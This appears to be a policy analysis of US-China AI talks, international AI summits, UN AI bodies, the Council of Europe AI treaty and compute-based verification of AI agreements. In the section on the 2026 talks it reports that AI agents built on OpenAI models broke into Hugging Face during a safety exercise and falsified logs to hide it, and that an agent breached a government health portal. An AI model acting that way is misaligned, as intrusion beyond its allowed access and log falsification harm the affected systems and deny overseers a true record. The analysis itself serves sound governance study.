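On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. It is a narrow political commitment that covers only the decision itself. In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the Pentagon had gone further, promising to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing the president's decision and carrying it out. A leader could therefore keep the Lima commitment and still personally order a launch because an AI system had wrongly reported incoming missiles.

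### Did track two make the nuclear statement possible?

Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's AI centre before he retired in 2020, told KPBS that the Lima statement depended on years of quiet track two dialogue. For process tracing, his claim divides into four links.

| Link | Evidence for it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Participants discussed the rule | Fairly good: Shanahan's testimony, and years of unofficial talks on military AI | Minutes or dated papers |
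| They briefed officials who had not yet adopted it | None in Washington, which had already adopted it; plausible in Beijing | Any record of a briefing in Beijing |
| The idea then appeared in government papers | None in public | Chinese government files |
| Negotiators drew on those papers | None in public | Drafts of the Lima text |

The rival explanation is that both governments already wanted humans to control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France made this commitment together in 2022 at a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, publicly invited China and Russia to do the same. So American officials did not need an unofficial meeting to come up with the idea or propose it to China. China had called for human control of weapons in a 2021 paper on military AI. Its Communist Party also insists on absolute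 command of the army, so it has little reason to let software start a nuclear war.

This explanation shows well why the two governments could agree, but it doesn't explain the timing. In November 2023 the *South China Morning Post* reported that Biden and Xi were about to pledge to keep AI out of the control of nuclear weapons, but they didn't do so until a year later. In July 2024 China suspended official talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan. So Beijing probably supported keeping AI out of nuclear control all along, but was unwilling to say so jointly with Washington until something changed its mind.

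Unofficial talks could have helped at that point. Chinese experts might have assured their government that the wording concealed no wider demand, such as limits on the size of China's arsenal. But official contacts could have done the same. Officials had met in Geneva, and Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, spent three days in Beijing that August. Biden was also about to leave office, which gave both leaders a reason to reach some agreement.

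Shanahan's claim that the statement "was only possible" because of track two is therefore too strong. The weaker claim that the dialogues made Beijing more comfortable with a rule it already accepted is plausible, but the evidence for it comes mainly from participants' own accounts. A memo from a Chinese participant to the foreign ministry, dated before the Lima text, would be stronger evidence than more interviews.

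### How the talks resumed in 2026

The Trump administration did not at first continue the AI dialogue. A former official quoted in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) said he had urged the incoming team to continue it, but that they "didn't seem particularly interested". Officials in the same article said that alarm in both capitals over Mythos, a powerful new model from the American company Anthropic, had led to quiet discussions about reviving an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026.

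After that visit, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the presidents had agreed to hold an AI dialogue between their governments, according to the Chinese government's website, gov.cn. They had not yet settled how or when. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* says they discussed the idea without formalising it.

AI systems then caused security incidents. During a safety exercise in July, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and falsified logs to hide what they had done. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. That breach occurred in June, during internal training and evaluation, and OpenAI found no evidence that individual records had been accessed, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November,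 but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

These incidents may well have shaped what Washington asked for next, though they cannot have started the talks, which go back to May. On 20 September, after meeting China's vice-premier He Lifeng in New York, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. At least on the American side, this sequence fits Haas's theory that leaders look for help after a shock.

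It is much less clear whether unofficial experts supplied the idea. The scientists in Venice had called for agreements on incident reports two years earlier, but hotlines are an old and obvious idea. Researchers at both institutions behind the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue commented favourably on an AI incident channel after Bessent had announced the proposal, so their comments don't show where the idea came from.

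Economic officials in both governments have also replaced the security and foreign policy officials who met in Geneva. China's commerce ministry said the two sides held their first AI dialogue during the eighth round of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This gives AI a place in talks that both presidents care about, but ties the dialogue to a trade truce that runs only until 10 January 2027.

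### The American and Chinese texts

Trump and Xi confirmed the arrangement in Washington at the end of September, and each government published its own short description. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed to establish it |
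| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | Agreed | Agreed |
| What counts as an incident | Not stated | Not stated |

The name is the most visible difference. The White House said that both leaders had chosen Trump's term, "super intelligence". Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording" and kept its own. The difference could matter later if one side argued that an accident with an ordinary model was not a "super intelligence" incident. For now, the Trump administration uses the term for AI in general.

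The two governments differ more seriously over what the dialogue should lead to. Michael Kratsios, the American president's science adviser, warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026)). Three days after the summit ended, a Chinese spokesman said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, alongside the dialogue with the United States (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). An organiser who hopes this dialogue will grow into an international institution would find the American government openly opposed and the Chinese government preferring to work mainly through the United Nations.

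The American side has said more about the agenda. Bessent mentioned AI agents that escape control, and cyber and biological weapons capabilities that reach non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. These are close to the topics that ranked highest in Kimmel's poll. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent added methods for testing models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). China's public summary listed none of these specific subjects, according to EconoTimes.

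Neither text creates a legal obligation. They are separate press summaries of a political commitment.

### What an incident channel needs

An incident channel is useful if it stops one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, or gives that government time to limit the damage. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese ministry the way one entered the Australian portal, Chinese investigators might trace the intrusion to American servers and assume that an intelligence agency was responsible. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the governments have not said which incidents would qualify or what each would tell the other.

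First, a government must find out about the incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that both countries would need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Existing rules only partly do this. California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. China requires network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, but it wrote those rules for networks in general.

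Companies may also be slow to understand what has happened. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack (August 2026), the attack took place on 11–13 July, but OpenAI did not discover that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July. Even with a perfect channel, the United States would not have warned China until a week after the attack ended.

The two governments then need to decide how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack by an AI system that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and thinks both leaders should hear quickly about anything affecting nuclear command systems.

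A simple model shows why the threshold depends on trust. Let p be the chance that the other government would otherwise take the incident for an attack, L the loss if it did, q the chance that a warning would correct the mistake, and c the cost of revealing the incident. Sending a warning is worthwhile when

$$pqL > c$$

With invented values of L = 1,000, c = 10 and q = 0.5, a government should warn whenever p is above 2 percent. If the other side disbelieves most warnings and q falls to 0.05, it should warn only when p is above 20 percent, so many incidents would go unreported. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua told The Straits Times that the mechanism does not need strategic trust, only an admission that both countries are vulnerable. He is right that they need not trust each other's intentions, but they do need to believe each other's messages.

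The channel also needs staff, and Triolo suggests technical people in existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. The nuclear precedent is encouraging. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union opened centres that exchange notifications in standard formats around the clock, so a message does not have to wait until a minister is available. As of 17 November, public materials did not cover who would staff the AI channel or what either side should do after receiving an alert.

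Finally, the sender has to protect its secrets. A full explanation of how an agent escaped would show a rival what the model can do and which defences failed. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security applies to warnings as well as inspections. A first message could probably omit most of this and give only the time, the affected systems, whether the incident was continuing and whom to contact. Triolo thinks the channel's durability would depend on how well the two countries protect sensitive information.

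### The 2015 cyber pledge and the call in 2023

The United States and China have tried similar arrangements before. In September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi promised that neither government would carry out or knowingly support online theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. They also set up a ministerial dialogue on cybercrime and a hotline for disputes over requests for help. Washington had been preparing sanctions, so Beijing had a reason to agree.

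Intrusions by suspected Chinese groups fell, but FireEye, an American security company that counted them, found that the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. Xi was then reorganising the army and punishing corruption, which may have stopped officers from hacking companies for private profit. By 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking the pledge. The two governments had not agreed on how to establish who was behind an intrusion, or on penalties for breaking the pledge.

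An incident channel is a smaller commitment, because governments have to warn each other about incidents but do not have to change their behaviour. A government has less to gain by breaking such a promise, but a withheld warning is also hard to detect, because the other side would learn of it only by discovering the incident independently.

The defence telephone link shows a different problem. On 4 February 2023, after an American fighter had shot down the Chinese balloon, Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his counterpart, Wei Fenghe. The equipment presumably worked, but the Chinese defence ministry refused the call and later said Washington had not created the right atmosphere for one. Chinese officials have long suspected that crisis arrangements encourage American forces to take more risks near China, so they may see refusing to talk as a way to discourage those risks. American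 officials also failed to reach Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade.

AI incidents may be easier in this respect, because warning of a laboratory accident doesn't imply a right to fly or sail anywhere. But the same reluctance would apply to an incident during a crisis over Taiwan, when a misunderstanding would be most dangerous.

### Delay and display

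Sceptics think that talks like these let governments appear responsible while they race each other. They can point out that Washington and Beijing agreed to open an AI dialogue in November 2023, met once, and then agreed to open one again in May 2026. Meanwhile, the rivalry has intensified. On 8 September 2026, American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying the abilities of American models by training on their output, which Beijing denied. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in data centres abroad.

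Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, expects the alert system to do little to reduce competition and notes that it doesn't include private companies. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows. China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up, which gives neither side much reason to slow down.

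Much of what the leaders have said in public is fairly criticized as being for show. It is harder to support the claim that the talks delayed regulation, because that would mean a government was ready to restrain its companies but held back while talks were under way. Trump gave a different reason in September, when he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The talks also did not bring China any relief from chip controls, which kept tightening.

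Supporters of the channel can accept nearly everything the sceptics say about rivalry and still defend it, because rivals are the states most likely to mistake an accident for an attack. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 while their arsenals were growing. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thinks the most realistic first goal is a conversation about how each country sees the risks. That conversation would be worthwhile if it led to named contacts and a test of the line. If neither existed a year after the Washington summit, the sceptics' explanation would be more convincing.

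### Shenzhen and the round due in November

On 19 November Trump and Xi met for the third time in 2026. Xi called for coordination to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). In an interview the next day, reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

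This would be much broader than the Lima statement, which covers only nuclear weapons, but it is much less firmly established. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of it in any written statement from the talks, and the published Chinese account refers to human control of AI without mentioning the military. Bessent did not define a "major" operation, and his wording would allow a commander to order an attack and then let software choose every target.

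United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported on 21 November that the two governments had confirmed a separate round of the dialogue for 27 November and were preparing it through their trade consultations. Public reports do not establish that the meeting took place or produced anything.

| Result | Place on the five-step path | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Statements by the International Dialogues on AI Safety, 2023–2025 | Step 1, unofficial meeting | Little public evidence of transfer to officials |
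| Geneva, May 2024 | Step 3, official talks | One round |
| Lima nuclear statement, November 2024 | Step 4, political commitment | Covers only the decision to launch |
| Beijing summit, May 2026 | Step 3, a promise of official talks | No format or date |
| Dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Step 4, political commitment | No published threshold or staff |
| Shenzhen understanding on military AI, November 2026 | Step 4 at most | Rests on Bessent's spoken account |

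None of these has reached step 5, a standing institution. The two countries' military talks on maritime safety come closer. Under a 1998 agreement, their navies and air forces hold annual talks on avoiding accidents, and they met again in Shanghai in November 2026 (Arab News' *China, US hold annual maritime military safety talks in Shanghai* (2026)). China cancelled the talks in 2022 over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan and returned to them in 2024. They had a format and a regular place in both militaries' calendars, so officials could restart them without negotiating a new arrangement. The AI dialogue had no such routine when the Biden administration ended.

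## AI summits, United Nations bodies and the Council of Europe convention

Representatives of 28 countries and the European Union held an AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain on 1 and 2 November 2023, two weeks before Biden and Xi agreed to start official AI talks. Since then, governments have held three more AI summits, created two United Nations bodies and concluded a treaty. This diplomacy involves many more countries than the US-China talks and has produced institutions faster. But those institutions have little power over the United States and China, the two countries that build the most advanced systems.

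### Four summits

| Summit | Who signed the main text | Who stayed out | What governments said they would do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | No leading AI state | Commission a scientific report and meet again |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU | China | Propose thresholds for severe risks before the next summit |
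| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations, including China and India | The United States and Britain | Cooperate on public-interest AI and on energy use |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Nearly 90 countries and organisations, including the United States and China | No leading AI state | Share tools and research voluntarily |

In the Bletchley Declaration, governments warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They kept both of their practical promises by publishing a scientific report and holding the next two summits, in South Korea and France.

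Ministers took on a harder task in Seoul, promising to work on thresholds, the levels of capability at which a model would pose severe risks unless its developer took precautions. Chinese officials attended but did not sign. Nine months later in Paris, France dropped the word "safety" from the summit's name, calling it the AI Action Summit. The meeting concentrated on investment and access to the technology, and its statement contained no thresholds.

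The United States and Britain, the two governments that refused to sign in Paris, had nearly opposite complaints. American Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could kill the AI industry. Britain said the text was too vague about global governance and did not deal properly with national security.

In New Delhi, Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said that "we totally reject global governance of AI". In *Bucking 'Huge Consensus' at India Summit, Trump Admin Opposes Global AI Guardrails* (2026), published the day before the summit's declaration, Common Dreams expected the United States to stay out. The United States did sign, which was consistent with Kratsios's statement because the declaration listed only voluntary initiatives and gave nobody authority over AI developers. The Indian minister in charge had told reporters that "we are just trying to maximize the number" of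 endorsements. A host with that aim has a strong reason to remove anything a reluctant government might object to, so the long list of signatories is weak evidence of how far they agree. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom made a similar point about treaties that require little.

*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, says the summits have become a more structured, recurring process. The schedule supports this, and Switzerland is due to host the next summit in 2027. But the series has no secretariat or budget of its own, each host chooses the theme, and no host has to report on what governments promised at the previous summit. The thresholds could therefore lapse without anyone formally abandoning them.

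The Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 group of rich democracies started in 2023, may be fading in a similar way. Companies use its reporting framework to describe how they manage risks. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) note in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that officials updated the framework in May 2026, but the G7 leaders, who had invited AI executives to lunch, did not mention the process in the texts they adopted a month later.

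### What companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies, including Zhipu AI from China and the main American developers, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. Chinese and American companies therefore went further than their governments in making shared commitments on this subject.

The companies agreed to test their models by attacking them as a hostile user might, and to protect the models' weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. Each also agreed to publish a framework that set thresholds for severe risks before the Paris summit. Each promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds. The promise is strong as written, but each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether it has crossed them.

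According to ITU, a civil society group's Seoul Commitment Tracker showed after the deadline that six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly complied and six had fallen short. Outsiders could check this because the commitments had a set date and called for a public document. It matters more whether a company follows its framework when a rival is about to release a better model, but outsiders cannot check that as easily.

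Part of the promise has since become binding through domestic and European law, without governments negotiating a treaty. California now requires large developers to publish such a framework, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for one. The Seoul commitments may have made these rules easier to write, but legislators could have copied the idea without the summit, because Anthropic and OpenAI had both published frameworks in 2023.

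Companies made new promises in New Delhi on quite different subjects. They agreed to share anonymous statistics on how people use AI and to test models in more languages.

### The safety report and the institutes

The International AI Safety Report is the clearest lasting result of the Bletchley summit. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and Britain's AI institute provides the secretariat. An interim version came out before the Seoul summit, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. Two shorter updates came out in late 2025 because the field was changing too fast for a yearly report.

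FoxxeLabs' *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts 29 nations, the UN, the EU, the OECD (a group of mostly rich economies) and more than 100 experts as contributors to the second edition. It overstates their agreement by calling the result a global scientific consensus. The second edition describes several disputes among experts, and the governments nominated advisers without having to endorse the findings. The United States backed the first edition but declined to back the second.

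Bengio also convened the International Dialogues on AI Safety and now co-chairs the UN's scientific panel. His career is a visible example of someone moving from unofficial talks into official work, but it is weaker evidence that the talks led to that work, since he was already famous when Britain chose him.

The national AI safety institutes have changed more. Britain and the United States announced theirs around the time of the Bletchley summit, to test advanced models for their governments. In November 2024, ten members, including the EU, Japan and Kenya but not China, launched an international network in San Francisco. In an early exercise, several institutes tested the same model and found that small differences in method could change the results, which gave them a practical reason to keep working together.

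During 2025 the British body, the American body and the international network all dropped "safety" from their names. In February Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute and shifted its focus towards crime and national security. In June the Trump administration renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By the end of the year the network had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

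The testing continued, however. Tanner and colleagues report that in May 2026 CAISI announced agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, having already made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. It is less certain that CAISI will stay at the centre of this work. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme under which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a new model before release. The Treasury and two security agencies lead the scheme, while CAISI's parent agency only advises. The order does not specify what the government should do with the access beyond deciding whether a model falls under the scheme.

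### A scientific panel at the United Nations

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, appointed an advisory body on AI in 2023. It recommended a scientific panel, and governments accepted the idea in September 2024. The United Nations' *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* records that Guterres reminded the panel of this origin when its members first met. Officials had asked for the advice, as they had with the Geneva Conference of Experts in 1958, so it passed easily from the experts to governments.

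The founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), sets these rules for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI:

- It has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest.
- It publishes one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive".
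- It deals only with non-military AI.
- UN staff support it within existing budgets. States, companies and foundations may give money, but the gifts must be public.

The Assembly adopted this resolution in August 2025 without a vote. When it appointed the panel's members in February 2026, the same American administration that had let the resolution pass demanded a recorded vote and called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports 117 votes in favour and two against, from the United States and Paraguay, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee, who it said had links to a state-owned bank. Although the US government opposes the panel, two of the 40 members are American scientists,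 according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*.

The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after its members took office. Its main warnings, summarised in The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*, are that capabilities are growing faster than scientists can understand them, that few methods exist for controlling highly autonomous systems, and that most countries, including rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. The panel also found that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15 percent.

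The co-chairs, Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, chose not to recommend policies because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, but they do not approve the panel's text this way. This lets the scientists write faster and more freely, but also means that no government has had to accept any of the findings.

### The Global Dialogue

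The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of up to two days at which governments hear the panel's report. The first took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Tanner and colleagues call it the first AI forum in which all 193 UN members sat at the same table with companies and civil society. But the co-chairs' summary counts delegations from 163 countries and more than 3,000 participants, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. Co-chair Rein Tammsaar of Estonia had earlier given figures of over 100 countries and 2,200 participants, according to the Global Network Initiative. Even by the lowest of these figures, the meeting was far larger than any of the US-China talks.

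Guterres asked governments to concentrate on safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. Written comments submitted beforehand suggest that many governments would order these differently. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with computing power, data and skills) first, while most other groups ranked safety first. China had already asked the panel to treat capacity as a core issue. A country with no advanced AI industry may reasonably worry more about missing out than about losing control of systems it does not build. But a forum where most governments think this way is more likely to agree on sharing the technology than on restraining it.

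Just before the meeting, Komaitis (2026) warned in *The Three Temptations Facing the UN's First Global AI Dialogue in Geneva* that the Dialogue would become largely irrelevant if it avoided security. The Dialogue cannot cover military AI, which the resolution rules out, but it can still discuss cyberattacks and the security of advanced models. In a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues, some participants thought the panel's report had moved the UN towards addressing security, while others found the Geneva debate abstract.

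The Dialogue is not yet a secure institution. Four offices, including the ITU and UNESCO, share its secretariat (United Nations, 2026), and governments have authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027. EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a UN press release, presents continuity as an area of consensus because more than 500 submissions included a request for the process to continue. That is about a third of the more than 1,500 submissions.

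### Rival clubs

China and the United States are also building their own groups. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China first proposed in 2025. Tanner and colleagues see it as an attempt to build an alternative structure for governing AI. The United States leads Pax Silica, a non-binding partnership on the supply of chips and minerals with 24 signatories. In June, the United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement favouring growth in AI.

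Each group could turn into a working institution, with staff and money from a powerful sponsor. That would be a form of consolidation, but it would not help much with an agreement between rivals if each side's institution consisted only of its friends.

### A binding treaty with wide exemptions

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the European Union, has produced the only treaty devoted to AI in general. Its members negotiated the text for two years with the EU and 11 non-member states, including the United States and the Vatican, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. Civil society groups and academics also took part. Foreign ministers adopted the treaty in May 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU were among those who signed it on the first day, that September, according to Irish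 Tech News' *Council of Europe first ever global treaty on AI*.

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence requires its parties to make sure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess risks, provide oversight and give people a way to seek a remedy. CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) describes it as covering the whole life of a system, from design to decommissioning, but the exemptions remove much of this:

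- Matters of national defence fall outside the treaty altogether.
- A party need not apply it to activities that protect national security, though it must still respect international law.
- Research and development on systems not yet available for use are exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights or democracy.

The research exemption matters a good deal for advanced AI because some of the dangers that worry scientists, such as a model escaping its developer's control, could arise inside a company before it releases anything.

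The treaty applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. American negotiators had wanted to leave other companies out unless a state chose to include them, and the European Commission resisted. Under the compromise, each party must address the risks from private companies, either by applying the treaty's main duties to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". According to the Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, Norway will apply the duties to companies, while Ukraine chose other measures.

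The EU will apply the convention's requirements through its own AI Act. In the summer of 2026 the EU postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems by 16 months, which also delays much of what the convention would require of companies. The EU could do this without consulting any other signatory.

### Five ratifications

The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them by members of the Council of Europe, according to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101 (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), and the EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). In late October, the EU was still the only one of the 21 signatories to have ratified it.

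The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five required but not towards the three that must come from Council members. Its 27 member states belong to the Council, but none has signed separately, because the EU acts for them. The three will therefore probably have to come from the 15 other Council members that have signed, such as Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. Once the required ratifications are in, the treaty takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. If four more states, including three Council members, had ratified by 10 December 2026, it would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

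This is a much lower bar than the one in the 1996 test ban treaty, and no single country can block the convention from entering into force. But it can also enter into force without the countries that matter most for advanced AI. The United States signed under President Biden but has not ratified, and it seems unlikely to do so soon given what Kratsios said in New Delhi. China did not take part in the negotiations and has not signed. According to the UN panel's figures, about 90 percent of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers is in these two countries, so even if every other country joined, only about a tenth of it would be in countries bound by the treaty.

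The convention does not yet bind the leading developers to anything new, because American companies that sell in Europe would have to follow European law even without it. It could still matter as a framework convention if its parties later add a protocol. But it is a human rights treaty that leaves out defence, so the parties would have to extend its scope to deal with a race between military powers.

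### Consolidation after three years

| Body | Who provides staff and money | What could end it |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Mainly the British government | A British decision to stop |
| Network of institutes | Each member's national budget | Members losing interest |
| UN scientific panel | Existing UN offices and voluntary gifts | Members' terms end on 11 February 2029 |
| UN Global Dialogue | Four UN offices | No session authorised after May 2027 |
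| Council of Europe convention | The Council of Europe | It may never get four more ratifications |

All the bodies that have done regular work so far test models or assess evidence. A government can use a test result or a scientific report whatever its policy on regulation, which may explain why CAISI survived a president who rejected his predecessor's approach to AI. CAISI lost its old name but kept much of its work, the opposite of what happens in Julia Gray's "zombie" organisations. Judging the network of institutes only by its titles would wrongly suggest that it lapsed in 2025.

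Promises to restrain companies or governments have fared worse. Ministers had promised only to propose thresholds, yet they dropped them within nine months. Thresholds survive in company frameworks and a few laws, but no other government can check whether they are followed.

Three years is a short time in diplomacy. Governments needed two and a half years to get from the Vienna Convention on ozone to the Montreal Protocol, and almost seven to get from the Villach conference to the climate convention. The impatience comes from the speed at which AI is advancing. The UN panel estimated that the capacity of AI agents for software tasks doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, it would have grown at least 35-fold in the three years from Bletchley to November 2026.

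In the session that opens in September 2027, the General Assembly may decide whether to continue both UN bodies. The United States has no veto there, and only Paraguay voted with it in February 2026. But the resolution gave the panel no new money, so even if a large majority voted for renewal, the panel would still depend on donors and on staff that other UN offices can spare.

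## Whether an AI agreement could be verified

Since about 2023, a small group of researchers has been studying how one government could check whether AI developers in another country keep promises like those made in Seoul. Most start with computing power, because training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips, and it is easier to count chips than to track ideas.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that has not yet gone through peer review, divide the job into four checks:

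- Developers have reported their large computing jobs accurately.
- The reported jobs follow the rules.
- Known data centres are not running unreported jobs as well.
- Nobody has a hidden data centre.

A government that wants to cheat needs to evade only one of these checks. If inspectors would catch 95 percent of violations of the first three kinds but only 30 percent of hidden data centres, a cheating government will hide a data centre. Baker and colleagues therefore want several independent "layers" of evidence for every check. They describe six: security features inside chips, devices that monitor the traffic between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

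### A worked example: declaring large training runs

Suppose an agreement requires developers to declare every training run above 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The size of a run, C, is the number of chips (N) times each chip's top speed (S), the share of that speed it achieves in practice, called utilisation (u), and the running time (t):

$$C = N \times S \times u \times t$$

Nvidia's H100, a common training chip, can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. With 10,000 of them at 40 percent utilisation for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds,

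$$C = 10^4 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 7.8 \times 10^6 \approx 3.1 \times 10^{25}$$

The developer must declare this training run because it passes the threshold on its 29th day. With 100,000 chips, the run would pass it on the third day, so inspectors who came every three months would often arrive too late to stop it.

Inspectors can count the chips and look up their speed, but utilisation is harder to establish. If the developer claimed 10 percent utilisation instead of 40, the same run would appear to use 7.8 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. Power meters might reveal the false claim, because the chips would draw more electricity than they need at 10 percent utilisation.

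A developer could also split the run among four sites with 2,500 chips each. Each site would then do 7.8 × 10²⁴ operations, and the developer could claim that each was exempt. The rule therefore has to count all the computing that goes into one model, including earlier training that a developer might present as a separate project. Splitting makes training less efficient because the sites must exchange updates over slower connections, but engineers are getting better at it.

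Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest limiting those connections to make cheating harder. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence. Inspectors would confirm that chips sit in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and only slow links to the outside. The slow links could carry text answers to users, but not the updates that training needs. By the formula above, one such group would take about six years to reach 10²⁵ operations. The slow links would also obstruct legitimate services that send images or video.

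Better algorithms weaken the rule even if nobody cheats. If the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of g each year, a threshold T has to fall to T/gʸ after y years to cover models with the same ability. With an illustrative g of 3, the threshold after two years should be about 1.1 × 10²⁴, which 1,000 chips could reach in 32 days. Keeping the old threshold would leave out dangerous models, but enforcing the lower one would require the parties to monitor many more and much smaller sites.

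Researchers also disagree on how much computation should trigger a ban on training. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which name a threshold. Their thresholds for an outright ban range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold difference. The lowest comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft by Scher and colleagues for a coalition that the United States and China would lead. The draft also limits further training of existing models, which a rule covering only initial training would miss.

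Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could hold back a given AI ability indefinitely, but they think verification could give governments time to understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread.

### Counting chips and finding hidden ones

New chips would be relatively easy to track. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that make the most advanced ones, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines those factories depend on. Inspectors could record each chip as it leaves the factory and follow it to a data centre.

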